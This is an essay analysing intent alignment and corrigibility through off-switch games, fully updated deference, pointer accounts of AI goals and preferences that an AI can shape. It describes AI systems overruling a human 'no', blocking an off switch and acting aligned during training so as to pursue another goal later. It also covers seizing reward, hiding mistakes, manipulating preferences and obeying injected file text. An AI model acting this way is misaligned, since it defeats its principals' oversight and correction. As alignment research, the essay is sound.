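The machine stops asking once its probability rises above about 0.95, even though nothing about the woman has changed. At that level of confidence, it calculates that her veto is more likely to be a slip than a warning.

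Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also find that an overconfident machine is hard to correct but an underconfident one isn't much use, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

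Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of error in human feedback can lead an AI to stop deferring to it. In his example, an assistant called Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like a hotel, with her payoff equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, Rob does better by booking without asking. For any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob stops deferring.

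Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. A machine that defers does what the human decides, while one that learns takes her answer into account and then makes its own decision, which in the email example can mean overruling her. Starting from 0.99, a single "no" from a woman who errs one time in ten lowers the probability that she wants the email deleted to about 0.92. Deletion is still worth 7.5 on average, so the machine goes ahead. A second "no", independent of the first, would lower the probability to 0.55 and the machine would stop, but by then the email is gone. A machine that started from 0.7 would have stopped at the first "no".

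Neth thinks this undermines the motive for the off-switch game. The designers made the machine uncertain because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and uncertainty was supposed to make it defer anyway. If humans can err, whether it defers depends on its prior, and the right prior may be just as hard to write down. He also doubts that real machines would always value learning. The proof assumes that they maximise expected utility and are certain to update exactly by Bayes' rule, but exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

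A confident prior can make a machine uncorrectable even when the human makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks, starting from a stack of two. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second could take it at the side or on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot is 75 per cent sure that she wants the second. She puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if she were alone calculates that someone who wanted the second shape would have done this half the time. Its belief in the first shape therefore rises only from 25 to 40 per cent, and it completes the second. It would also have completed the second shape if she had put the block on top. She cannot prevent the mistake whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds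 confident in the wrong shape.

Their solution is for the robot to interpret her move as a message. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that obvious by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this interpretation settles the robot's uncertainty in one step and lets the human correct the robot whatever it believed at the start. The method assumes that she is thinking about how the robot will interpret her. A person who wanted the second shape but absent-mindedly put her block at the side would get the first. They reply that a robot that responds more strongly to people's actions still gives people more control over the result.

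### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only evidence the machine can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a machine with other sources of evidence might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. This possibility is the basis of the best-known objection to the whole approach, which *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out on Arbital, a website of articles explaining AI alignment.

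Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to learn from people, but no lasting reason to let them overrule it, as the email example can show. If the probability that the woman wants the email deleted is 0.7, and she errs 10 per cent of the time, asking her is worth 5.7. Now suppose the machine can block its off switch, read her letters and watch her for a month, and would then know for certain what she wants. It would delete the email only if she wanted it gone, which is worth 7 minus any loss from the delay. If that loss is less than 1.3, the machine does better by blocking the switch. It does so while still quite unsure what she wants, because it can predict that it will find out.

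Losing her veto would matter little if the machine really did end up knowing what she wanted, because she would still get the right result. The worry on Arbital is that updating will lead the machine to the wrong place, even with all the evidence in the world. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI that has somehow come to care about filling the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When its makers try to switch it off, they point out that it isn't sure which colour people prefer, and that if it lets them carry on without it, there will at least be plenty of the right colour. The AI asks them what the colour is, they tell it, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. It was unsure only about the colour, and nothing it could learn would have changed its goal of making paperclips.

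Alexander published replies from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped develop assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such proposals. Russell thought the paperclip case assumed its conclusion. A machine could end up certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero, which they shouldn't do. If the prior left out the truth but included something 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Russell saw no problem with a machine putting off shutdown to keep observing if the observing was guaranteed to be harmless. If it wasn't, the machine would have a reason to ask permission for that too.

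Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He believes that any learning rule anyone can currently state would leave that average far from what people value. A machine with a perfect rule would do the right thing without correction, but if the designers had left out a line of code, the machine would not let them add it.

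Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the machine could end up with a model of human wishes that no evidence would correct. If it couldn't, Russell's argument works. Some defenders of assistance games think this means the objection is about bad priors rather than deference. They think that if the prior includes the truth, a machine that resists shutdown because it expects to do better probably would do better. Others point out that the fully updated machine may be a long way off, and that research on human values might keep pace with AI in the meantime.

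These replies are reasonable, but they leave the relational view with a problem. In an assistance game, feedback matters because it is evidence of what the principal wants, so it stops mattering once the machine has enough evidence or gets better evidence elsewhere. Anyone who thinks the principal must keep a say indefinitely needs a different reason for thinking so.

### Corrigibility as continuing delegation

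Some researchers supply that reason by treating corrigibility as delegation that never becomes final. The principal lends the system authority to act and can always take it back. The system looks for opportunities to be overruled and doesn't close them off. On this account, the timing of an instruction matters as well as its content. A rule that the developers wrote before release and that nobody can later change is part of the system's fixed specification, even if the right people wrote it, whereas an instruction that the principal can revise while the system is running is part of an ongoing delegation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains both kinds of rule, some that a later message from an authorised party can override and others that it can't.

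In the email example, a delegate of this sort treats "no" as a decision and leaves the archive alone, even when it estimates that deletion is still worth 7.5. At a probability of 0.99, asking is worth 0.81 less than deleting at once. But suppose the machine's 0.99 is a result of bad training and a well-informed observer would say 0.7. Deleting at once would then be worth only 1, while asking would be worth 5.7, which is 4.7 more. If designers think there is more than about a 15 per cent chance that the machine is overconfident in this way, they do better on average with one that always asks.

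The machine can't easily do this calculation for them, because if it shared their doubts about its estimate, the estimate would already be lower than 0.99. Arbital runs into the same difficulty in describing a solution. The machine would have to believe that its conclusions about human wishes would still be wrong after it had considered all the evidence, including the evidence that people were trying to shut it down. But when ordinary reasoners discover a mistake, they correct it and trust the corrected answer. A standing veto avoids the difficulty because the machine doesn't have to agree that the veto is needed.

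It is less clear how to build a system that respects a veto in this way, or what would stop it from talking the principal out of using one. Some people also think the demand goes too far. They argue that if a machine could work out what people valued better than they could say it, deferring to them would eventually serve no purpose beyond politeness.

### How much of this is feedback

One defender of corrigibility as continuing delegation concedes that the way an AI system responds to feedback is part of what the system is like now, which seems to count against the relational view. If the woman says "no" to two machines, and one leaves her email alone while the other deletes it, the difference between them must be internal, because they received the same feedback from the same person. The same was true of the two code-writing systems.

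The experiments fit this. The networks behind the Minecraft assistants had already finished training when people played with them. Both the AssistanceZero assistant and the fine-tuned one could see players' actions, but players praised only the first for learning from corrections. Language models also seem to differ in a similar way. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared how well models stayed aligned with a task during interaction, using one benchmark of professional work and another of command-line tasks. General capability explained 43 per cent of the differences between models on the first and 50 per cent on the second. A component unrelated to capability explained a further 39 per cent on each, although the statistical evidence for it was borderline on the professional tasks. The paper describes alignment with the task as a stable feature of a model's behaviour across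 domains, as one would expect if it depended on something the model brings to each conversation.

Feedback can't be all there is to alignment, because it achieves nothing if the system ignores it. But the example of the two women still stands, because even a system very well disposed to respond to feedback has to learn from outside that one of them would hate a five o'clock flight.

"Only feedback" is too narrow even here, because the information need not come as a message from her. If the system sees in her calendar that she has a hospital appointment at eight that morning, it has learned something about what she wants, even though she hasn't corrected or rated anything. Better inference could let it ask fewer questions, perhaps far fewer. It could not replace her power to overrule the system, which is meant for cases where the inference is wrong. But that power doesn't seem to me a reason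 to reject internal structure, since the system must also be disposed to respect her veto.

Alignment also doesn't have to lapse whenever feedback stops. If the woman is on a plane for nine hours and can't answer messages, her assistant may make worse guesses about what she wants, but it is still trying to do it. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because of how it would behave if somebody dropped it. Similarly, the assistant can remain disposed to accept her corrections during hours when she sends none. But the disposition has to be directed at her, not at whoever is typing on her laptop, and a full description of the assistant's internals would have to explain what makes that so.

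## The view that the model holds a reference and the principal fixes what it refers to

If an assistant serves a particular woman, and not whoever is typing on her laptop, something in it must be directed at her. On the pointer view, an aligned model contains a state that refers to what its principal wants, together with a disposition to act on it. The weights can hold both, while the principal's own mind fixes what the state refers to. In programming, a pointer stores the address of a value rather than the value itself, so the value can change while the pointer stays the same. Similarly, a waiter can write "soup of the day" on both Monday and Tuesday, but the kitchen decides which soup arrives. The pointer view adds a claim about the model's internals to Christiano's de dicto reading.

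*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) contains an early version of the idea. It considers trained systems that have goals and search for ways to achieve them, and describes two ways such a system could come to genuinely pursue the objective its developers trained it on. Training might adjust the system's goal until it matches the objective, which the paper calls internal alignment. Or the system might learn to represent the objective as part of its knowledge of the world, and training might then make its goal "point to" that knowledge, which the paper calls corrigible alignment.

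An internally aligned system needs a full copy of the objective from the start. A system with a pointer can store less because it can look up parts of the objective in its surroundings each time it runs. Training that favours compact solutions might therefore favour the pointer, although looking things up takes time.

The pointer in this paper refers to the training objective, which may not be what anybody wants. According to the paper, such a system would be corrigible with respect to that objective, "though not necessarily the programmer's intentions". A pointer account of intent alignment still needs an explanation of how a state inside a model could come to refer to a person's wishes.

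### Two people and one folder

Joan and her brother Victor have copies of the same folder of family photographs and use copies of the same model. Both send it the message "clean up the folder". Joan wants the duplicates deleted, but Victor wants the photographs sorted by year and none deleted, because he doesn't trust software to recognise a duplicate.

The two copies have the same weights and the same input, so each possible action has the same probability for both. Let *d* be the probability that a copy deletes the duplicates without asking, and *s* the probability that it sorts the files without asking and deletes nothing. A copy can't do both, so

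*d* + *s* ≤ 1.

Joan gets what she wants with probability *d*, and Victor does with probability *s*. If *d* is 1, the copies always serve Joan and never Victor. If each copy in effect tosses a coin, Joan and Victor each have an even chance. Whatever weights the developers choose, a model that acts without asking will fail at least one of the two at least half the time.

Now suppose the model asks whether to delete the duplicates or only sort the files. Joan replies "delete them" and Victor replies "only sort". Because the inputs differ, the same weights can produce different actions. Both people can get what they want every time if they answer correctly, but each has to answer one question.

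This result depends on having nothing else to tell the two apart. If Victor's folder had contained the note "keep everything", his copy might have served him without asking. The result also depends on no action satisfying both, and moving the duplicates into a separate folder might come close.

This example, like the one about the two women and the early flight, proves that a complete description of a model's internals can't show whether its action will match what a person wants. But it doesn't prove that alignment lies outside the model, because the policy of asking is in the weights, and the copies are as alike when they succeed as when they fail.

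Even a copy that asks may have no pointer. Desktop programs have long asked "Are you sure?" before deleting a file, and nobody thinks they represent the user's wishes. A pointer should show up in more varied behaviour. Suppose Victor writes that he couldn't bear to lose a single picture, and the next day misreads the question and answers "delete them". A program with a fixed rule would delete the files, while a system aiming at what Victor wants would have a reason to check.

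*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions for counting an internal state as a belief, and two of them also apply to pointers. The state should occur across different domains, and it should typically help generate the system's output. A pointer to what Victor wants would therefore have to help generate the output both when he was booking a flight and when he was sorting photographs.

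### Twin Earth

Before the siblings answer, their two copies are in the same internal state, but one copy's goal concerns Joan and the other's concerns Victor. In 1975 Hilary Putnam gave a well-known argument that this is possible. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H<sub>2</sub>O. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth, neither of whom knows any chemistry, both say "there is water in the ocean". The man on Earth is talking about H<sub>2</sub>O and his double is talking about XYZ, because those are the liquids they have drunk and swum in. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". This is a form of externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

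David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if externalism is correct, what an AI system believes or aims at probably depends on its environment as well as its computational structure. He distinguishes wide content, which depends on the environment, from narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker. The man and his double differ in wide content but share the narrow content, which a phrase such as "the clear liquid around here" roughly expresses. In the folder example, the narrow content of each copy's goal would be something like "do what the sender of this message wants", while the wide content would be about Joan in one case and Victor in the other.

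The comparison with Twin Earth covers only part of the example, because a pointer to what Joan wants involves two links. The first is from the model to Joan, and her sending the message helps establish it. The second is from Joan to her wish, which may change next week even if the model is still working for her. The system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has identified the right person but is wrong about what that person wants. If a system identifies the wrong person, it is working for somebody else, even if it understands that person's wishes well.

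"The owner of this account" and "whoever is typing" may refer to the same woman for years, until somebody steals her laptop. Because the descriptions are different, a model that aims to serve the owner differs internally from one that aims to serve whoever is typing. Good enough tools could in principle detect that difference, but examining the model's internals would not show who owned the account.

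### Attitude and content

Chalmers's larger proposal is that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the duplicates are gone", and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Researchers need to know the proposition as well as the active concepts, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active may be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the attitude, because "the duplicates are gone" could be the system's goal or its report on the folder.

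So a probe can find what Joan wants in a model's activations without showing what attitude the model has toward that content. The model may only be recording her wish, as the small model in Kwon's experiment sometimes seems to have done. Chalmers thinks probes suit belief-like attitudes but don't obviously extend to goals, because researchers would need independent information about the goals.

His long-term aim is "thought logging", a tool that lists a system's attitudes as they arise. His sample log, for a chess program, lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log for Joan's copy might list the goal of leaving the folder as the sender wants it, a judgement with probability 0.5 that the sender wants the duplicates deleted, and then the goal of asking. The log for Victor's copy would be the same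 until he answered.

To name Joan and Victor in the log, the tool needs facts from outside the model. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, although it isn't obvious in advance how to specify them, and some may be unknown. Researchers could instead log only narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many purposes. They could also combine the two methods, using descriptions where they lack facts. The combination seems best suited to intent alignment. A log of narrow content could show developers that a model aims to do what the account's owner wants, and they could look up the owner in the account records.

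Chalmers also separates dispositional attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are currently active and would be encoded in its activations. People have the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Similarly, a model's weights could encode the general goal of doing what its principal wants, and the model could form the goal of deleting forty photographs only after Joan has answered. Training that finished last year would only have needed to instil the general goal.

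Whether language models have goals is controversial. Chalmers tries to avoid the issue by using a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind, so that even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein address the stronger claim that language models have minds. They distinguish internal representations from dispositions to act, both of which the pointer view needs, and argue that language models meet key conditions for representation under several leading theories.

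### Goals as the best interpretation

Some philosophers doubt that a goal has to be an identifiable state inside a system. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis worked on what they called radical interpretation. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson's interpreter knows only Karl's behaviour. Both interpreters look for the beliefs and desires that make the best overall sense of Karl.

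Interpretationism goes further and holds that having beliefs and desires consists in being open to such an interpretation. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it as the view that a system has these attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They use it to address a puzzle about language models, which seem able to refer to new things and not only to reproduce existing text as a photocopier does. This would be easy to explain if the models had beliefs and intentions. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, and they make no claims about consciousness.

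On this view, Joan's copy could have the goal of doing what she wants without containing a separate part that served as a pointer, as long as that goal explained the copy's behaviour well across many situations. This could be true even if models contain no search process to retarget, as Rohin Shah suspected, because thousands of small dispositions could still add up to one goal. Researchers might therefore find no pointer in the weights and wrongly conclude that the model didn't have the goal.

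*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives an example that shows why it is hard to decide which behaviour counts. Developers train a system to go to corner A of a grid, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they will modify it to go to A from then on, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they will leave it alone, and it can reach B on the other three.

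An interpreter who has seen only the first two runs will conclude that the system wants to reach A. An interpreter who knows what the system would do on all five will get the goal right. But what the system would do later depends on its weights, which Lewis's interpreter could examine, unlike Davidson's. Chalmers reports that purely behavioural programmes like Davidson's have gradually fallen out of favour. His own version for AI starts from the computational facts, including weights, activations and training history, and adds relevant facts about the environment.

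The grid also shows that the pointer view, as stated so far, is incomplete. To get through training, the system has to represent what the developers reward and act accordingly, so it has a reference to their objective and, for two runs, a disposition to act on it. It is still misaligned, because it goes to A only so that it can reach B later. An aligned system would have to pursue what its principal wants as an end in itself.

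Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are less sure that interpretation will work on AI systems at all. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024), they argue that radical interpretation needs a subject with something like beliefs, desires or rational action, and that familiar AI systems probably have nothing like desires. They allow that a similar method might succeed if it took into account that people build these systems to satisfy their own desires. They also argue that a system's English output doesn't necessarily have its usual English meaning, so a model's statement that it wants to help may not mean what it appears to.

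Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the output of language models has no literal meaning, because the models lack the kinds of intentions that literal meaning requires. If they are right, a model's account of its goals is poor evidence of what those goals are. But the model's activations could still carry information about Joan's wishes, and that information could still affect what the model does. On Chalmers's broader notion of a goal, that may be all the pointer view needs.

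### What the pointer refers to

Joan wants the duplicates gone, writes a message, looks at the result, feels pleased and clicks a rating, which the training program turns into a number and uses to train the model. Her wishes, her messages, her approval and the number are usually correlated during training, so a state in the model that tracks her wishes will also track the other three.

A case in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) raises the same problem. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question. It then explains that developers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different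 data, the same program might have learned to predict political affiliation.

Cappelen and Dever take an externalist approach, in which a system's causal history helps to fix what its output means. But a credit-scoring system's history seems consistent with two meanings. Its score could measure creditworthiness, or it could predict what a human assessor would have said, and the two differ wherever the assessors were prejudiced. For a model trained on Joan's ratings, the two possibilities are what she wants and what she would rate highly.

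Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most theories of what a mental state represents. Information principles are based on what the state correlates with, and use principles on what it leads the system to do. Since all the candidates for what the state represents correlate with it in training, we have to choose between them by use, which means looking at what the system does in cases where the candidates differ.

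| What the state refers to | A case that separates it from what Joan wants | What the system would tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| The text it receives | A file in the folder contains the words "delete everything" | Delete everything |
| The rating | It can record a top rating itself | Record the rating and leave the folder alone |
| Joan's approval | It has deleted a photograph she would miss but hasn't noticed is gone | Hide the loss |

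A system whose state referred to what Joan wants would ignore the words in the file, leave the rating to her, and tell her about the photograph.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a formal reason to worry about how training would settle this. It analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. People give the agent a large reward when something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what that something is. It may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and, as Cohen et al. write, "no observation can refute that". The agent then has an incentive to take control of its own reward, which researchers call wireheading.

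Mistakes in the ratings make the problem worse. Suppose that doing what Joan wants earns a good rating in 95 of 100 training tasks, but that in the other five, a good rating goes only to something that looks right to her and isn't what she wants. A system that always does what she wants gets 95 good ratings, while one that always aims for a good rating gets 100. If training affects which of the two develops, it favours the second.

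But a trained network may not be much like the idealised agent. Some researchers think that ratings shape a network's habits and aims without the network having to form a theory of what the ratings mean. If it came to care about Joan's wishes before it knew anything about ratings, it might have no reason to switch to aiming at ratings. Their critics answer that ratings can never penalise a system for aiming at ratings, so if that aim arises, training will not remove it.

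Language models learn a great deal about what people want before anyone rates their outputs. Researchers at Anthropic describe a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A base model continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm recommendation. The researchers argue that to write this, the model had to represent what both characters wanted and believed. Such representations could serve as a pointer to what a principal wants, but later training may or may not connect them to the model's own goals.

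The developers' intentions can't supply the connection. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's output can have meaning because of what its designers intended. That may explain why the name "Joan" in a reply refers to Joan, but the developers of a system that hides deleted photographs presumably also intended it to serve her.

Even a state that does refer to Joan's wishes can go wrong if the system is able to change them. Suppose the model considers persuading her that family photographs are clutter, so that she would be happy with an empty folder. If it judges plans by what she would want afterwards, the plan looks excellent. If it judges them by what she wants now, the plan looks terrible. The second method is easy to build when the standard of judgement is a function inside the system, because the system can apply the function as it stands to each imagined future.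 It is much harder when the standard is Joan's judgement, which the system can only estimate. *The Pointers Problem* describes telling an AI to "do what we would want you to do" as an extra problem that would remain after the system could learn human values and translate them into its own concepts. (Wentworth's original pointers problem was about that translation, because people's wishes concern things as they themselves conceive of them.)

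### Whether this is the specification the structural view wanted

A disposition to follow a pointer does seem to be the kind of thing defenders of the structural view were looking for. It is in the weights, Joan's and Victor's copies both have it, and someone with good enough tools could describe it without having heard of either of them. It also addresses the case of the two developers who want opposite things, because the same structure can amount to alignment with whichever of them the system works for.

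The description would be incomplete in the same way as a description of a compass. The maker can test a compass without knowing where its owner will take it, but on a steel ship the needle may swing away from north even though nothing in the compass has changed. Similarly, developers might one day be able to show that a model will try to do what its account's owner wants, as long as it receives good evidence about who that is. They could not show from the weights that it would receive such evidence. If a thief convinced the model that he was Joan, it would work for him even though nothing inside it was faulty.

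The description would also have to include much of what the relational view asked for. It would have to specify when the model asks for guidance, whose answers it relies on, how much a correction changes its estimate of what the principal wants, and what it does when that estimate implies the correction is mistaken. The choice of referent matters most in this last case. The machine that overruled a woman's "no" and deleted her email was following its best estimate of what she wanted, so a pointer to her wishes doesn't guarantee that she can stop the system.

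Designers could make the state refer to the principal's decisions instead, but the machine would then also carry out mistaken ones, such as Victor's "delete them" when he misread the question. They could also combine a pointer to wishes with the standing veto that defenders of corrigibility want, although that is more complicated than a single pointer.

The pointer view also assumes that the state has something definite to refer to. Joan may never have considered whether two shots of the same birthday cake, taken a second apart, are duplicates. If so, there may be no fact about what she wants done with them until the model asks her, and how it asks may affect her decision.

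## Whether the principal has a definite intention to match

Joan's two shots of the birthday cake illustrate a general objection. Unless the principal wants something definite, there is nothing for a structure to match, feedback to track or a pointer to refer to. Herd called intent alignment a short-term target in reply to a critic who doubts that people have such definite wants. The critic has some idea of what it would mean to align a system fully with somebody's values, but not to align it mostly with their intent, because the critic thinks neither people nor institutions have a single coherent intent.

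Suppose the director of a small museum tells an AI system to tidy up the catalogue before the auditors arrive on Friday. She might want it to correct the spelling, fill in missing purchase dates, or remove the entries for objects nobody can find. The system can use its own judgement or ask her. If it asks, her answer ("just make it look decent") will be ambiguous too, and at some point the system has to stop asking and start work. If she adds that it mustn't miss anything, the system has to weigh thoroughness against the deadline as she would, even though she may never have thought about such a case.

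The critic also thinks the system should refuse a request whose consequences the director herself would consider horrible, even if it understands the request perfectly. This requires it to distinguish what she wants at the moment from what she would endorse on reflection. According to the critic, a system that did all this well enough would be acting on what people would want on reflection. One that did it less well would eventually do something its developers didn't want, probably by the time AI systems were better at alignment research than the best humans. The critic admits to being confused and asks to be corrected.

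### What people would want on reflection

The critic calls acting on such reflective wishes coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the objective for a powerful AI system. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, as opposed to his decision, is to take box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. A friend who knew would help him by handing him box B.

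In the full proposal, as LessWrong describes it, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up together for longer. It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and keep the desires that converged.

Fred could confirm the friend's guess by opening the box, but nobody can confirm a prediction about a wiser version of herself that way. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that people can't get into the idealised states of mind that such proposals describe, so nobody can give feedback from one. They also doubt that there is a single correct answer to what a person would want across all her changing selves. If they are right, intent alignment might turn into extrapolated volition and still have no definite target,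 so the critic's argument proves less than it seems to.

### Intent in the short term

Herd concedes part of the objection, agreeing that long-term intent alignment is "pretty much incoherent" because people don't have many long-term intentions. His own target, following a person's instructions as she meant them, concerns only what she wants now.

In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, Herd argues that an approximate understanding of instructions is good enough, because the principal can correct the system or shut it down. She can also tell it to check with her before it acts, a policy he calls "do what I mean and check". At the museum, the system might propose correcting spellings and dates but leaving the lost objects listed. The director then only has to judge that proposal, without working out everything she wants from catalogues.

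A commenter objected that Herd had drawn a sharp distinction where there is a continuum. The commenter argued that an intent-aligned system gets better at understanding what people mean as it gains common sense, and that at the limit it would be aligned with their deep values. That may be true at the limit, but a system can interpret a request about spelling without being close to it. Interpreting a request to cure cancer would bring the system much closer.

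Even if intent is restricted to the short term, a principal's intentions at different times can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. She meant both instructions when she gave them. If the assistant always follows the latest one, Alice can't bind herself in advance, as she intended to with the first.

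Herd discusses a related difficulty in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. A system that cares most about following its last instruction has a reason to block the next one, which might cancel the job. A system that cares most about receiving the next instruction has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't receive instructions while it is off. Herd suggests ranking the system's priorities: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then do the current job. He says this feels uncomfortably like a "clumsy hack". It might work, but the designers, not the principal, would then decide which of her instructions take precedence.

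### A hijacked channel

The critic replied that the same trouble arises even in the short term. Suppose a disgruntled programmer takes over the official channel through which the developers instruct their system. If the system obeys him, it either can't recognise a hijacking or gives little weight to what its developers actually want. If it ignores him, it must have some other way of determining what they want, which the developers will find harder to inspect. The critic suspects that a system nearly immune to such interference would be hard to distinguish from one aligned with its developers in the long term.

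This leaves out a third option. If a former curator logs in as the museum's director and orders the system to delete the loan records, the system can hold the job and phone the director. Bank clerks do this when a customer's account sends an odd payment request. They don't need to know the customer's deepest values, just roughly what she would normally ask for and a way to reach her that the intruder doesn't control. The rejoinder does show that following instructions as they were meant takes more than reading the latest message, but not that the system must extrapolate anybody's volition.

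The practical problem is still serious, and Herd says he has no good solutions for it. A system has to distinguish its principal from increasingly sophisticated impostors and know what to do if she is missing or dead. He worries more about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Training that emphasises instruction-following could make a system more likely to follow instructions from people with no authority to give them.

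### Several principals

A group can lack a single intention even when each member has a definite one. Suppose the museum receives a bequest, and its three trustees rank the ways of spending it as follows.

| Trustee | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Mend the roof | Buy a painting | Free entry |
| Ben | Buy a painting | Free entry | Mend the roof |
| Carla | Free entry | Mend the roof | Buy a painting |

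Anna and Carla prefer the roof to the painting, Anna and Ben prefer the painting to free entry, and Ben and Carla prefer free entry to the roof. Whichever option the system funds, two of the three trustees prefer the same alternative. Better inference can't help, because the system already knows their full rankings.

Cycles of this kind are a standard example in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Eckersley that uses impossibility results from this field to show that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement.

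Readers of Herd's post on the two kinds of alignment disagreed about what was achievable. One thought AI could basically be aligned only to the intent of individuals, or perhaps very small groups. Another rejected averaging people's values, partly because some people want to harm others, but thought a widely acceptable compromise on political rules was possible. Herd suggested aligning systems to whatever values everyone shares.

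Real boards have procedures for this. If the museum's rules say that the chair decides when the trustees are deadlocked, the system can treat her choice as the board's decision, and so can the trustees who disagreed. Großmann accepts that principles from a fair process are a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but says that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is a real difficulty, but people can write a procedure down and consult it before anybody acts, which they can't do with a collective state of mind. A procedure won't help in the critic's worst case, in which the organisation itself doesn't know who is in charge.

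### Preferences that form when somebody asks

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews long-standing psychological evidence that people often work out a preference when someone asks for it. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. Their stated preferences depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The wording and order of survey questions also change the answers.

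Choosing can change a preference too. People often value the chosen option more afterward and the rejected one less. Later research found this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. The evidence therefore suggests that people's answers are least reliable as reports when they had no firm view beforehand, not that they have no settled wishes. A system also has most reason to ask when people have no firm view.

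Joan might say yes if her copy of the model asks whether it should remove a redundant shot of the cake, but no if it asks whether she is willing to lose a picture of the party. Neither answer necessarily reflects a wish she already had. In an assistance game, by contrast, the human knows the true θ from the start, and her actions are evidence of it. If Joan's answer partly creates her wish, there is no earlier value of θ for the model to discover, however many questions it asks.

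Her answer can still matter. A diner who had no preference before the waiter came may order the fish, and the waiter should then bring it. The order settles what the diner wants, even though it reveals no earlier preference. Feedback can therefore settle a preference in a way that other evidence can't, but this also makes it important that the question is fair. Kanwal and Tran point out that a system that helps to construct preferences also helps to produce the signals it is optimising. If the only test is whether the system satisfies expressed preferences, one that shapes what people want can pass as easily as one that respects their choices.

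### Preferences the system can change

An earlier formal treatment, *Reward function learning*, describes a household robot that has been switched on but not yet told whether to cook or wash. The paper's ideal is a learning process that the robot cannot influence. This ideal is natural if the owner already has a task in mind, but it is harder to apply when the robot's behaviour affects what the owner comes to want.

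Carroll and colleagues model that situation with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version adds a set of cognitive states, again written θ, which cover anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The transition rule becomes

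*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

the probability of the next world state *s*′ and the next cognitive state θ′, given the current ones and the system's action *a*. One action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it.

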